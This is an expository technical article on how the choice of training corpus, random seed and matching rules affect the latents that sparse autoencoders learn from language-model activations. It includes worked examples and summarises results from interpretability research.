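# How the training corpus shapes the features a sparse autoencoder learns

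## What a sparse autoencoder is trained on and what it is meant to find

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers collect the training data by running the model on a body of text and recording its internal activity. Training produces a long list of directions, and researchers hope that each one stands for one concept in the model, such as Arabic script or the end of a harmful request. Two bodies of text can produce different lists, even for the same model, because of what the SAE receives as input and what its training minimises.

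### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the layer's activation at that token. The activation depends on the token and the text before it, so "bank" has a different activation after "river" than after "savings". Researchers can record activations at several points in a layer. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public release of more than 400 SAEs from Google DeepMind, uses activations from three points: the output of the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens; the output of the MLP, a block that processes each position separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

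In an MLP layer, each number in the activation is the output of one neuron. A few neurons stand for one concept, but many do not. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they can infer little about what the model is processing from knowing that it is active.

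The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model could therefore give each feature its own direction and represent an activation as the sum of the directions of the features present. These directions would interfere with one another, so a reading along one would also pick up a little of the others. When features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most tokens, few are present at once and there is little interference.

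Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in very small networks. They trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

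Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, either. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that features at right angles to each other also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neurons' axes. Bricken and colleagues show that training can favour a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. In their example, a neuron is either on or off, and four equally common features never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Shi and colleagues stress that the features of a trained model are usually unknown. Researchers can only estimate them, and an SAE is one way to do so.

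### Encoder, decoder and loss

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) assumes that every activation is a sparse weighted sum of unknown vectors, the network's true features. The autoencoder is meant to learn a dictionary of vectors with a close match for each true feature.

An SAE attempts this with two steps. An encoder turns the activation x into a longer list of non-negative numbers f(x), most of them zero, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation of x:

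$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of f(x) belongs to one latent, a hidden unit of the SAE. A latent has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which detects something in the activation, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which is the direction the latent contributes to the reconstruction. The number of latents is the dictionary width. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on their 512 neurons. Their paper, like most early ones, uses "feature" both for latents and for whatever the model itself represents. Lieberum and colleagues call the SAE's units "latents" to separate the two meanings. The distinction matters here because it is in doubt whether latents match what the model represents.

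For a single activation, the loss that training minimises is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the total activity of the latents multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses. (The decoder vectors have length 1, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty just by using smaller activities and longer vectors.) Sparsity suits text because, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a whole dataset may span many concepts while one sentence contains only a few.

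A small example shows the parts at work. Let activations have two dimensions and let the SAE have three latents, with decoder vectors d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, 0.8). Make each encoder vector equal to its decoder vector, as Cunningham and colleagues did, set every encoder bias to −1.2 and leave out the decoder bias. Now take the activation x = (3.2, 1.6). Its dot products with the three encoder vectors are 3.2, 3.2 and −0.64. Adding the bias gives 2, 2 and −1.84, and the ReLU turns the last of these into 0. The decoder returns

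$$2\,(1,\,0) + 2\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (3.2,\,1.6)$$

which is x exactly. If d₁ stood for French text and d₂ for cookery, the SAE would have described this token as part of a French recipe.

The same activation also equals 4.4 d₁ + 2 d₃, with no reconstruction error, but the latents' activities then add up to 6.4 instead of 4, so the penalty is higher. A dictionary with a vector pointing along x would have a lower penalty than either, since it would need only one latent, with an activity of about 3.58. Whether training produces that single "French recipe" latent or two separate ones depends partly on how often the two concepts occur together in the text.

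ReLU SAEs underestimate how strongly a concept is present because they rely on the L1 penalty to keep most latents at zero, and that penalty also shrinks the activity of the latents that remain. With λ = 0.32, the exact reconstruction has a loss of 1.28, but lowering both activities from 2 to 1.9 reduces the loss to 1.248, because the penalty falls by more than the reconstruction error rises. Later designs avoid this problem. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) developed TopK SAEs for language models at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. These keep the k largest values on each token and set the rest to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a design that keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens get more latents than others. After training, it switches to a fixed threshold. Rajamanoharan,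 Lieberum and colleagues (2024) presented JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*. These set a value to zero if it falls below a threshold learned separately for each latent, and they penalise the number of active latents rather than their total activity.

### Measuring an SAE's quality

L0 and explained variance appear in nearly every SAE paper. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, which is 2 in the example above. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation.

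Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. The real activation scores 100% and a vector of zeros scores 0%. If the model's prediction loss is 3.0 with the real activation, 3.4 with the reconstruction and 13.0 with zeros, the SAE has recovered (13.0 − 3.4) / (13.0 − 3.0), or 96%.

That figure makes the SAE look better than it is, because setting an activation to zero damages the model so badly that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 that recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its pretraining compute. Many papers now also report the increase in loss itself (0.4 in the example). None of these numbers shows whether the latents match the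 model's features, and McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) write in *Gemma Scope 2* that there is still no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

All three are also averages over some text, so they depend on which text is used. When Lieberum and colleagues tested their SAEs on different parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text, the increase in loss was smallest on formulaic mathematics problems and largest on Europarl, a multilingual dataset. They suspect that the mostly English training text is the cause.

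### Three bodies of text

Text is used at three stages, which are easy to confuse. The language model's training text shapes whatever features the model has. Researchers then run the SAE training corpus through the finished model, whose weights no longer change, and train the SAE on the resulting activations. Finally, they use text to label and test the latents. To label a latent, a person or another language model reads passages on which the latent is strongly active and describes what they have in common. Cunningham and colleagues scored such descriptions by asking a language model to predict, from the description alone, where the latent would be active in other passages.

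The three can coincide or differ. The interim report *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* separates them by comparing two SAEs trained on activations from the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained on activations from the Pile and the other on activations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations.

| | Text that trained the model | SAE training corpus | Text for labels and tests |
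|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 100 billion tokens of the Pile | 8 billion activations from the Pile | 100 million tokens of the same data, for displaying latents |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2's training data | 4 to 16 billion tokens, distributed like the pretraining text of the older Gemma 1 | Text like the SAE training corpus, and parts of the Pile |
| *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* | Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat's training data | 400 million tokens of either the Pile or LMSYS-Chat-1M | Both corpora for the quality metrics, about 4 million tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M for labels |

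A latent that is active on several kinds of passage will get too narrow a label if the text used for labelling contains only one of them. In the Qwen comparison, the labels for both SAEs came from chat text. That is fair for a question about chat behaviour, but some of the Pile SAE's latents might get different labels if Pile text were used. Relabelling changes only the description of a latent, while changing the SAE's training corpus can change the latents themselves.

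### The corpus as part of the objective

The loss given earlier was for one activation. What training actually minimises is its average over the whole set X of activations from the SAE training corpus, which Bricken and colleagues write out in full:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\Big)$$

Rajamanoharan and colleagues write the same thing as an expected loss over activations drawn from a dataset. TopK SAEs drop the penalty but keep the average. In each case, replacing X changes the function being minimised, even if the model, the architecture, λ and the random starting weights stay the same. If a share q of the tokens comes from chats and the rest from web pages, the loss is q times the average loss on chats plus (1 − q) times the average loss on web pages.

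These weights can be very unequal. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the data that Bricken and colleagues used. If an SAE reconstructed every one of those tokens with ten times the usual error, its average error would rise by only about 1.2%. Their SAE did learn a latent for Arabic script, so an SAE can still learn a concept that is rare in its training data. But an SAE has a limited number of latents and can use only a few at a time, so it cannot reconstruct everything well, and reducing error on one kind of text may increase it on another.

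Choosing a corpus also involves more than choosing documents. The sum runs over activations, so anything that decides which activations go into it, or how large they are, belongs to the choice:

- **Token positions.** Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million passages through their model, took 250 tokens from each and shuffled them so that every training batch mixed many sources. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens, so no activation in their corpus reflects more than 63 earlier tokens. Position makes a difference: Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error starts near zero and climbs steeply over the first few tokens of a passage.
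- **Filtering.** Lieberum and colleagues discard the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, along with padding. For their chat-model SAEs they also discard the fixed marker that opens the user's turn, because it is identical in every document and its activations are far larger than the rest. Squared error grows with the square of an activation's size, so a handful of huge activations could dominate the sum.
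- **Chat formatting.** A chat model expects its input in a set format, with markers around each turn. For the chat version of Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues took ordinary pretraining documents and wrapped them in these markers, as if a user had pasted each one in as a message. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took the SAEs they had already trained on pretraining text and trained them further on real user prompts with the model's own replies. Both releases offer SAEs for a chat model, but only the later one trained them on conversations. In the Qwen comparison both corpora received the chat format, so the markers alone cannot explain a difference between the two SAEs.

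Cunningham and colleagues aim to find a close match for every feature of the network. This aim doesn't mention a corpus, but the loss is a sum over one, so the list of latents could depend on the text even when the model is held fixed. If two reasonable corpora gave nearly the same list, the choice of corpus would be a technical detail, like the batch size. If the lists differed a great deal, the absence of a latent for some concept might be due to the corpus, and would then not be evidence about the model. To tell these cases apart, we need a rule for when a latent in one SAE counts as the same as a latent in another.

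## How to tell whether two autoencoders learned the same features

An SAE's latents have no natural order. Shuffling them while keeping each encoder vector paired with its decoder vector doesn't change the SAE's output, so latent 12 of one SAE has no special connection with latent 12 of another. To compare two SAEs, researchers therefore have to find each latent's counterpart and decide how similar the two must be to count as the same. They do this in several ways, and the choice of method can change the answer.

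### Matching latents by direction

Most comparisons start from the decoder vectors. Two SAEs trained at the same point in the same model have decoder vectors in the same space, so no text is needed to compare them. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d'_j\|}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

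The simplest rule matches each latent in SAE A to the latent in SAE B with the highest cosine similarity, so several latents in A may have the same match. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to give every latent in A a different partner in B, choosing the pairs to maximize the sum of their cosines. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter version. They run the algorithm once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors, and count a latent as shared only if it gets the same partner in both runs, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

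These rules can give different results even with three latents. Suppose B has latents for French, cookery and law, with decoder vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and A has decoder vectors a₁ = (0.96, 0.28, 0), a₂ = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and a₃ = (0, 1, 0). All these vectors have length 1, so the coordinates of each of A's decoder vectors are its cosines with B's three decoder vectors. B's encoder vectors equal its decoder vectors. The same is true of A, except that its first latent has encoder vector (0.6, 0, 0.8).

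| Rule, with a threshold of 0.7 | Partners of a₁, a₂ and a₃ | Latents of A that are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Best match, decoder | French (0.96), French (0.80), cookery (1) | 3 of 3 |
| One-to-one, decoder | French (0.96), law (0.60), cookery (1) | 2 of 3 |
| One-to-one, decoder and encoder must agree | The encoder matching pairs a₁ with law and a₂ with French, so only a₃ keeps its partner | 1 of 3 |

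The best-match result also depends on which autoencoder you start from. Starting from B, the law latent's best match is a₂, but their similarity of 0.60 is below the threshold, so only two of B's three latents count as shared. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would raise the one-to-one decoder result to three out of three.

In real dictionaries, allowing repeated partners makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share either way, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) that the two rules selected nearly the same latents. Best match also needs far less time and memory. According to EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, one-to-one matching of two SAEs with 131,000 latents took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

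The threshold matters more. EleutherAI chose 0.7 because it excludes over 99% of the latents for which the encoder and decoder matchings disagree. That is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2's residual stream, typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. But a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so two matched features can still be far from identical. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used 0.7 for SAEs on GPT-2 but 0.4 for those of Gemma Scope.

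### Five ways two dictionaries can differ

A latent without a close match may represent a concept that the other SAE missed. Low cosines can't establish this, because other differences also produce them. Leask and colleagues tested for missing information more directly by adding latents from a large SAE to a smaller one. If an added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, reconstruction should improve. Reconstruction got worse when they added latents that overlapped with existing ones.

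One autoencoder may also split a concept that the other represents with a single latent. Suppose A has one latent for French, while B has one for French legal text and another for French recipes, both pointing roughly in the French direction. A's French latent is then the best match for both of B's latents, but one-to-one matching leaves one of them without a good partner. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) works out an idealised case in which the narrow latents have exactly the same decoder vector as the broad one and are never active together. The decoder cosines are all 1, but the cosine between the broad latent's activity over a text and each narrow latent's is 0.71 when the concept is split into two equal parts and 0.5 when it is split into four.

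Merging is the same relation seen from the other SAE, but the merged concepts may have quite different directions to begin with. If A has latents for cats and dogs at right angles to each other, a single pets latent in B that points midway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just enough to count as a match. A latent midway between three such concepts has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so all three seem to be missing from B.

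Rotation is harder to spot. Let A have three latents along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and let B have latents along

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$$

B's vectors are also at right angles to one another and span the same space, but no cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67. Under any rule with a cosine threshold of 0.7, the two sets share no features. Only comparing the spaces directly shows that they are identical.

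Finally, two latents can have the same encoder and decoder vectors but different activation thresholds, so that one is active on every French word and the other only on strongly French passages. The cosine similarities between their vectors are then 1, and only comparing their activations on text shows the difference. A related case is absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive where a more specific one activates instead. Paulo and Belrose mention a latent for words beginning with L that may be inactive on "lion" because that word has its own latent.

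| Difference | Best match | One-to-one matching | What identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept missing | Not shared | Not shared | Adding the latent to the other SAE improves reconstruction |
| Split into narrower latents | Often shared, with several latents choosing one partner | At most one narrow latent shared | The narrow latents are active on different parts of the broad latent's text |
| Merged into a broader latent | Shared or not, depending on the angles | At most one of the original latents shared | The broad latent is active wherever any of the original ones is |
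| Rotated within a subspace | Not shared if the rotation is large | Not shared if the rotation is large | The two sets of vectors span the same subspace |
| Different activation threshold | Shared | Shared | The latents' activities differ on the same text |

### Same direction, different effect

The decoder directions of two latents do not always show whether the latents are active together. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that two SAEs can both reconstruct their input exactly and yet contain a pair of latents with a decoder cosine of 1 that are never active together. They also constructed a pair with decoder directions at right angles whose activities are always proportional.

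In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether removing matched latents has the same effect in vision encoders, models that turn an image into vectors. Li removed one latent's contribution at a layer, separately removed that of its one-to-one partner from an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the vision encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Across three settings that varied in vision encoder, layer and SAE width, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. Every pair that passed had cosine similarities above 0.7 between both its SAE encoder vectors and its decoder vectors, but only 59%, 79% and 89% of the pairs that met this condition passed in the three settings.

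Li's formula for the difference between the two contributions at the layer itself helps explain the failures. Relative to the squared size of the first contribution, the squared difference is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ the cosine between the latents' activities, and r the size of the second latent's activity relative to the first's. If two latents are active on exactly the same tokens and equally strongly, but have a decoder cosine of 0.7, the result is 0.6, well over Li's limit of 0.25. Even with the most favourable r, c must be at least 0.87 to meet the limit. A "shared" latent in the usual sense may therefore be a loose relative.

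Measures based on activity can also depend on the choice of text. Suvorikova and colleagues compared the same five SAEs on stories about animals and stories about families, and the average discrepancy was 2.6% higher on the family stories. The difference was small and did not appear consistently in larger models. Still, anyone comparing the activity of a web-text SAE and a chat SAE should say which text they used, or try both web text and chat.

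### The seed as a baseline

If an SAE trained on chats shares only half its latents with one trained on web pages, the corpus is not necessarily responsible. Two SAEs trained on the *same* corpus also differ if they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose measured this effect by itself. (The first version of their paper appeared in January 2025, and the final one at the ICLR conference in 2026.)

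They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using 8 billion tokens from the Pile. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed. Under their strict rule, two of these SAEs shared 42% of their latents. (An earlier EleutherAI blog post gave 53% for the same set-up.) For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. The two set-ups differ in model and corpus as well as width, but on Pythia alone the overlap also fell as the SAEs became wider. It also fell when more latents were active per token, and rose with longer training.

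The share of latents without a counterpart falls only slowly as SAEs trained with more seeds are compared. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight, and the trend suggested that some never would. Many of these unshared latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted with 87% accuracy where it would be active. Its similarity to the latent it was matched with in another SAE was only 0.10.

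The overlap between SAEs trained on different corpora means little without comparing it to the overlap between seeds on the same corpus. Suppose that two web-text SAEs with different seeds share 42% of their latents, and that a web-text SAE and a chat SAE, also with different seeds, share 35%. The corpus then accounts for only 7 percentage points of the 65% that are not shared, since 58% are not shared even when only the seed differs.

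Using the same seed for both SAEs doesn't solve the problem, because a common starting point can make them look alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed, and they suspect that this explains another team's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, make a similar criticism of archetypal SAEs, a design that ties decoder vectors to the training data and had seemed unusually stable. The original tests started both runs from the same dictionary, so they couldn't show whether different starts would lead to the same result. A fair baseline for a corpus comparison should also use fresh samples of the same corpus, because changing the corpus changes both the data and its order, which Paulo and Belrose held fixed.

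### How serious is the disagreement between seeds?

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the difference between runs is rotation. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2, again changing only the seed, and counted how often each latent had a match of at least 0.7 in the other runs. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. Roughly half the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

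Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but the main directions they spanned in one SAE also described the unstable latents of the others well. To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and put 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the other 80 features almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

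Rotation is therefore a credible cause of unstable latents, though Gerasimov and colleagues say it may not explain all of them. The subspace in GPT-2 is also far larger than a plane. Its effective dimension is about 60% of the full 768, or more than 450, so two latents can both lie in it and still be very different. Stable latents do seem to depend partly on real structure in the model, since they largely disappeared when the same procedure was applied to a GPT-2 with random weights.

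Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They think agreement between seeds can be high and that researchers should report it as a standard measure of quality. They match decoder vectors one-to-one and average the absolute cosines, which needs no threshold. In the three-latent example, this gives (0.96 + 0.60 + 1) / 3, or 0.85. For TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, the average reached 0.80.

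| | SAEs compared | Rule | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 latents, MLP of Pythia 160M | One-to-one, encoder and decoder, at least 0.7 | 42% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | 131,000 latents, MLP of Llama 3 8B | Same | 30% shared |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 latents, residual stream of GPT-2 | Best match, decoder, at least 0.7 | About 75% shared |
| Song and colleagues | 16,384 latents, residual stream of Pythia 160M | One-to-one, decoder, average cosine | Average of 0.80 |

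These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the rules, widths and layers all differ. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. But the rule doesn't fully explain their result, since 83% of their pairs had a cosine above 0.58, which means most of their latents had a fairly close counterpart.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for optimism. If every activation is an exact combination of k dictionary vectors, and no two such combinations give the same activation, then enough data determines the dictionary except for the order and scaling of its vectors. This property is called identifiability. The theorem they use guarantees it when the number of examples is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents from the dictionary. For 16,384 latents with 32 active, that is more than 10²⁰⁰ examples, and real SAEs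 don't reconstruct activations exactly. The result therefore shows that sparsity can make the dictionary unique, but doesn't guarantee this for an SAE trained on a language model.

Their simulations are closer to practice. When an SAE had twice as many latents as there were true features, its latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with those features, but latents from two seeds had only 0.77 with each other, because each SAE used its spare latents differently. With a tenth as many latents as features, the similarity was 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between seeds. Seeds can therefore differ because an SAE has too many latents as well as too few.

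Studies disagree about whether ReLU or TopK SAEs are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs were more stable, even at the same sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that 81% of latents were stable in a ReLU SAE with about 62 latents active per token, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with 64 active. However, the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were more stable. Their result comes from Pythia, while both results favouring ReLU come from GPT-2. Their ReLU SAEs also had many latents that were almost never active, which lowered the average stability.

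Latents that are never active at all, known as dead latents, are one target of a training method that Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose. In an ordinary SAE, a latent's encoder and decoder vectors can drift apart. The new method forces their dot product to be exactly 1. This is the value that perfect reconstruction requires in the simplest case, a single latent with no bias: if x = (w · x) d, then x points along d, and so w · d = 1. Training adjusts a free vector a, from which the method computes the encoder vector:

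$$w = a + \frac{1 - a \cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\,d$$

This leaves fewer ways for two seeds to produce different solutions. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs trained this way had a higher average best-match cosine across seeds than ordinary ones throughout training. The method also nearly eliminated dead latents, which made up about 20% of the smaller ReLU SAEs. This may explain part of the gain in stability, since training does little to push a latent that never activates toward a reproducible direction. The main runs were also short, at 50 million tokens, and ordinary SAEs also become more consistent across seeds as training continues.

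In these studies, the latents that differ between seeds tend to be rarely active. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average cosine similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the least active latents to 0.96 for the most active. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose found many exceptions, including unshared latents that were active more often than widely shared ones. If rarity does make a latent depend on the seed, changing the corpus could have a similar effect, because it changes which concepts are rare.

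## Why frequency and co-occurrence in the corpus decide which latents form

How often a concept appears in the corpus affects how much an SAE can lower its loss by dedicating a latent to it, and so whether the concept gets a latent at all. The other concepts that appear with it affect where the latent's decoder vector points and on which tokens the latent is active.

### Dividing up a limited number of latents

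Suppose that a model represents each concept by its own direction, as the superposition hypothesis holds, and that these directions are at right angles. Concept i appears on a fraction p_i of the tokens in the SAE training corpus, and each time it adds a vector of length s_i to the activation. Without a latent for the concept, each appearance adds s_i² to the squared error. With a latent whose activity is f, the loss from that appearance is (s_i − f)² + λf. This is lowest at f = s_i − λ/2, where it is smaller than s_i² by exactly (s_i − λ/2)². Averaged over the corpus, the latent therefore lowers the loss by

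$$g_i = p_i\,(s_i - \lambda/2)^2$$

The bracketed term is the error the latent removes when active, minus what it adds to the sparsity penalty. If s_i is below λ/2, the latent adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error. An SAE with N latents gets the lowest loss by assigning them to the N concepts with the largest g_i.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, put the problem more generally. They let an SAE spend n_i latents on feature i, write L_i(n_i) for the loss that remains on tokens where the feature is present, and look for the numbers that minimise

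$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If every feature is either absent or present at one fixed strength, each needs only one latent, and an SAE with N latents does best by representing the N most frequent features. This argument assumes that features never overlap in direction and that each latent responds to only one feature. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption holds for real SAEs.

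In the formula for g_i, the frequency p_i comes from the SAE training corpus, while the strength s_i depends mainly on the model, which stays the same when researchers change the corpus. A new corpus therefore changes the frequencies of concepts and reorders the list, so different concepts end up in the top N.

Extra latents do not always go to new concepts, though. Some features may have more than one dimension, like a position on a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as dozens of latents divided the circle into ever shorter arcs. Small improvements like these can lower the average loss more than learning a new concept would. If a feature is present on 1% of tokens and another latent for it reduces the loss by 0.002 each time, the average loss falls by 0.00002. That is twice the reduction from a latent that removes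 an error of 1 on one token in 100,000. In a simulation where only the most common feature behaved like the circle, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs waste latents this way. The SAEs stopped subdividing the circle early when the points also varied in their distance from its centre. But if real SAEs do waste latents, one trained on a corpus about a single subject might divide the most common concepts ever more finely before it forms latents for the rare ones.

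### A small share of chat text can be enough

An illustration with invented numbers shows how sensitive the result can be to the mix of text. Suppose that a concept appears once per million tokens of web text and once per thousand tokens of chat, and that an SAE learns latents only for concepts that appear at least once per 100,000 tokens. On web text alone the concept is ten times too rare. If chat makes up a share q of the corpus, the concept reaches the cut-off when

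$$q \times 10^{-3} + (1-q) \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-5}$$

which gives q ≈ 0.009, or 0.9%. In a corpus of a billion tokens, about 9 million tokens of chat would supply some 9,000 appearances of the concept, and the remaining 991 million tokens of web text would supply another 991.

The calculation treats the cut-off as fixed, although a latent used for a chat concept is no longer available for a web concept. The effect of this simplification depends on how quickly frequencies fall off. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common word is 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If concepts in web text and chat both followed this law, with no overlap between them, the cut-off would stay where it was and chat text's share of the latents would equal its share of the tokens. If frequencies fell faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.5 (the rate in Michaud and colleagues' simulation),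 chat text making up 0.9% of the tokens would get about 4% of the latents.

Frequency is also only one factor in g_i. When λ is small, a concept whose vector is twice as long as average can be about four times rarer and still get a latent. The example also assumes that the concept has the same direction and strength in both kinds of text, that it appears independently of other concepts, and that training finds the best allocation. A concept that appears once per million tokens would appear only 400 times in a corpus of 400 million tokens, the size used in the Qwen comparison. That may be too few for an SAE to learn from, even if a latent would be worthwhile. Researchers who care about a rare concept can oversample text that contains it, but the example doesn't show how well this works in practice.

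### Evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet

The allocation argument predicts that common concepts will have latents and rare ones will not, and that larger SAEs will have latents for rarer concepts. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found this pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Over a sample of 10 million tokens, 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead, respectively, which left about 12 million live latents in the largest SAE.

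Researchers tested whether an SAE had a latent for a concept by giving the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five latents most active on the last token. Claude then labelled each latent, and a person judged whether the label singled out the concept. The label "mid-20th century physicists" would not count for Feynman, but "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely qualify.

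London's boroughs gave a simple test of completeness. Sonnet could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet the largest SAE had latents for only about 60%, so the model evidently knew about boroughs that had no latent. An SAE can still represent a concept that lacks its own latent, since several broader latents can identify it together. Templeton and colleagues suggest that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City.

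They then tested how a concept's frequency related to whether it had a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Elements that appeared often in the training text almost always had a latent, while those that appeared rarely or never did not. Concepts had an even chance of having a latent at a similar frequency in all four categories. In each SAE, that frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which for the largest SAE meant a little less than once per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, the illustration's cut-off of once per 100,000 would suit an SAE with roughly 100,000 live latents, and a concept that appears once per billion tokens would need about a billion.

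Templeton and colleagues speculate that Zipf's law may explain the rule. Under the allocation argument, if the nth most common concept has frequency C/n and an SAE learns the N most common, the cut-off is C/N, which is inversely proportional to the number of live latents. A C slightly below 1 would reproduce their result. However, the cut-off was gradual. The chance of finding a latent rose smoothly with the logarithm of frequency, as expected if strength and co-occurrence also matter. Their counting method may also have made the cut-off look more gradual. They searched the text for the concept's name with a space on each side, which counts every use of "lead" as a mention of the metal.

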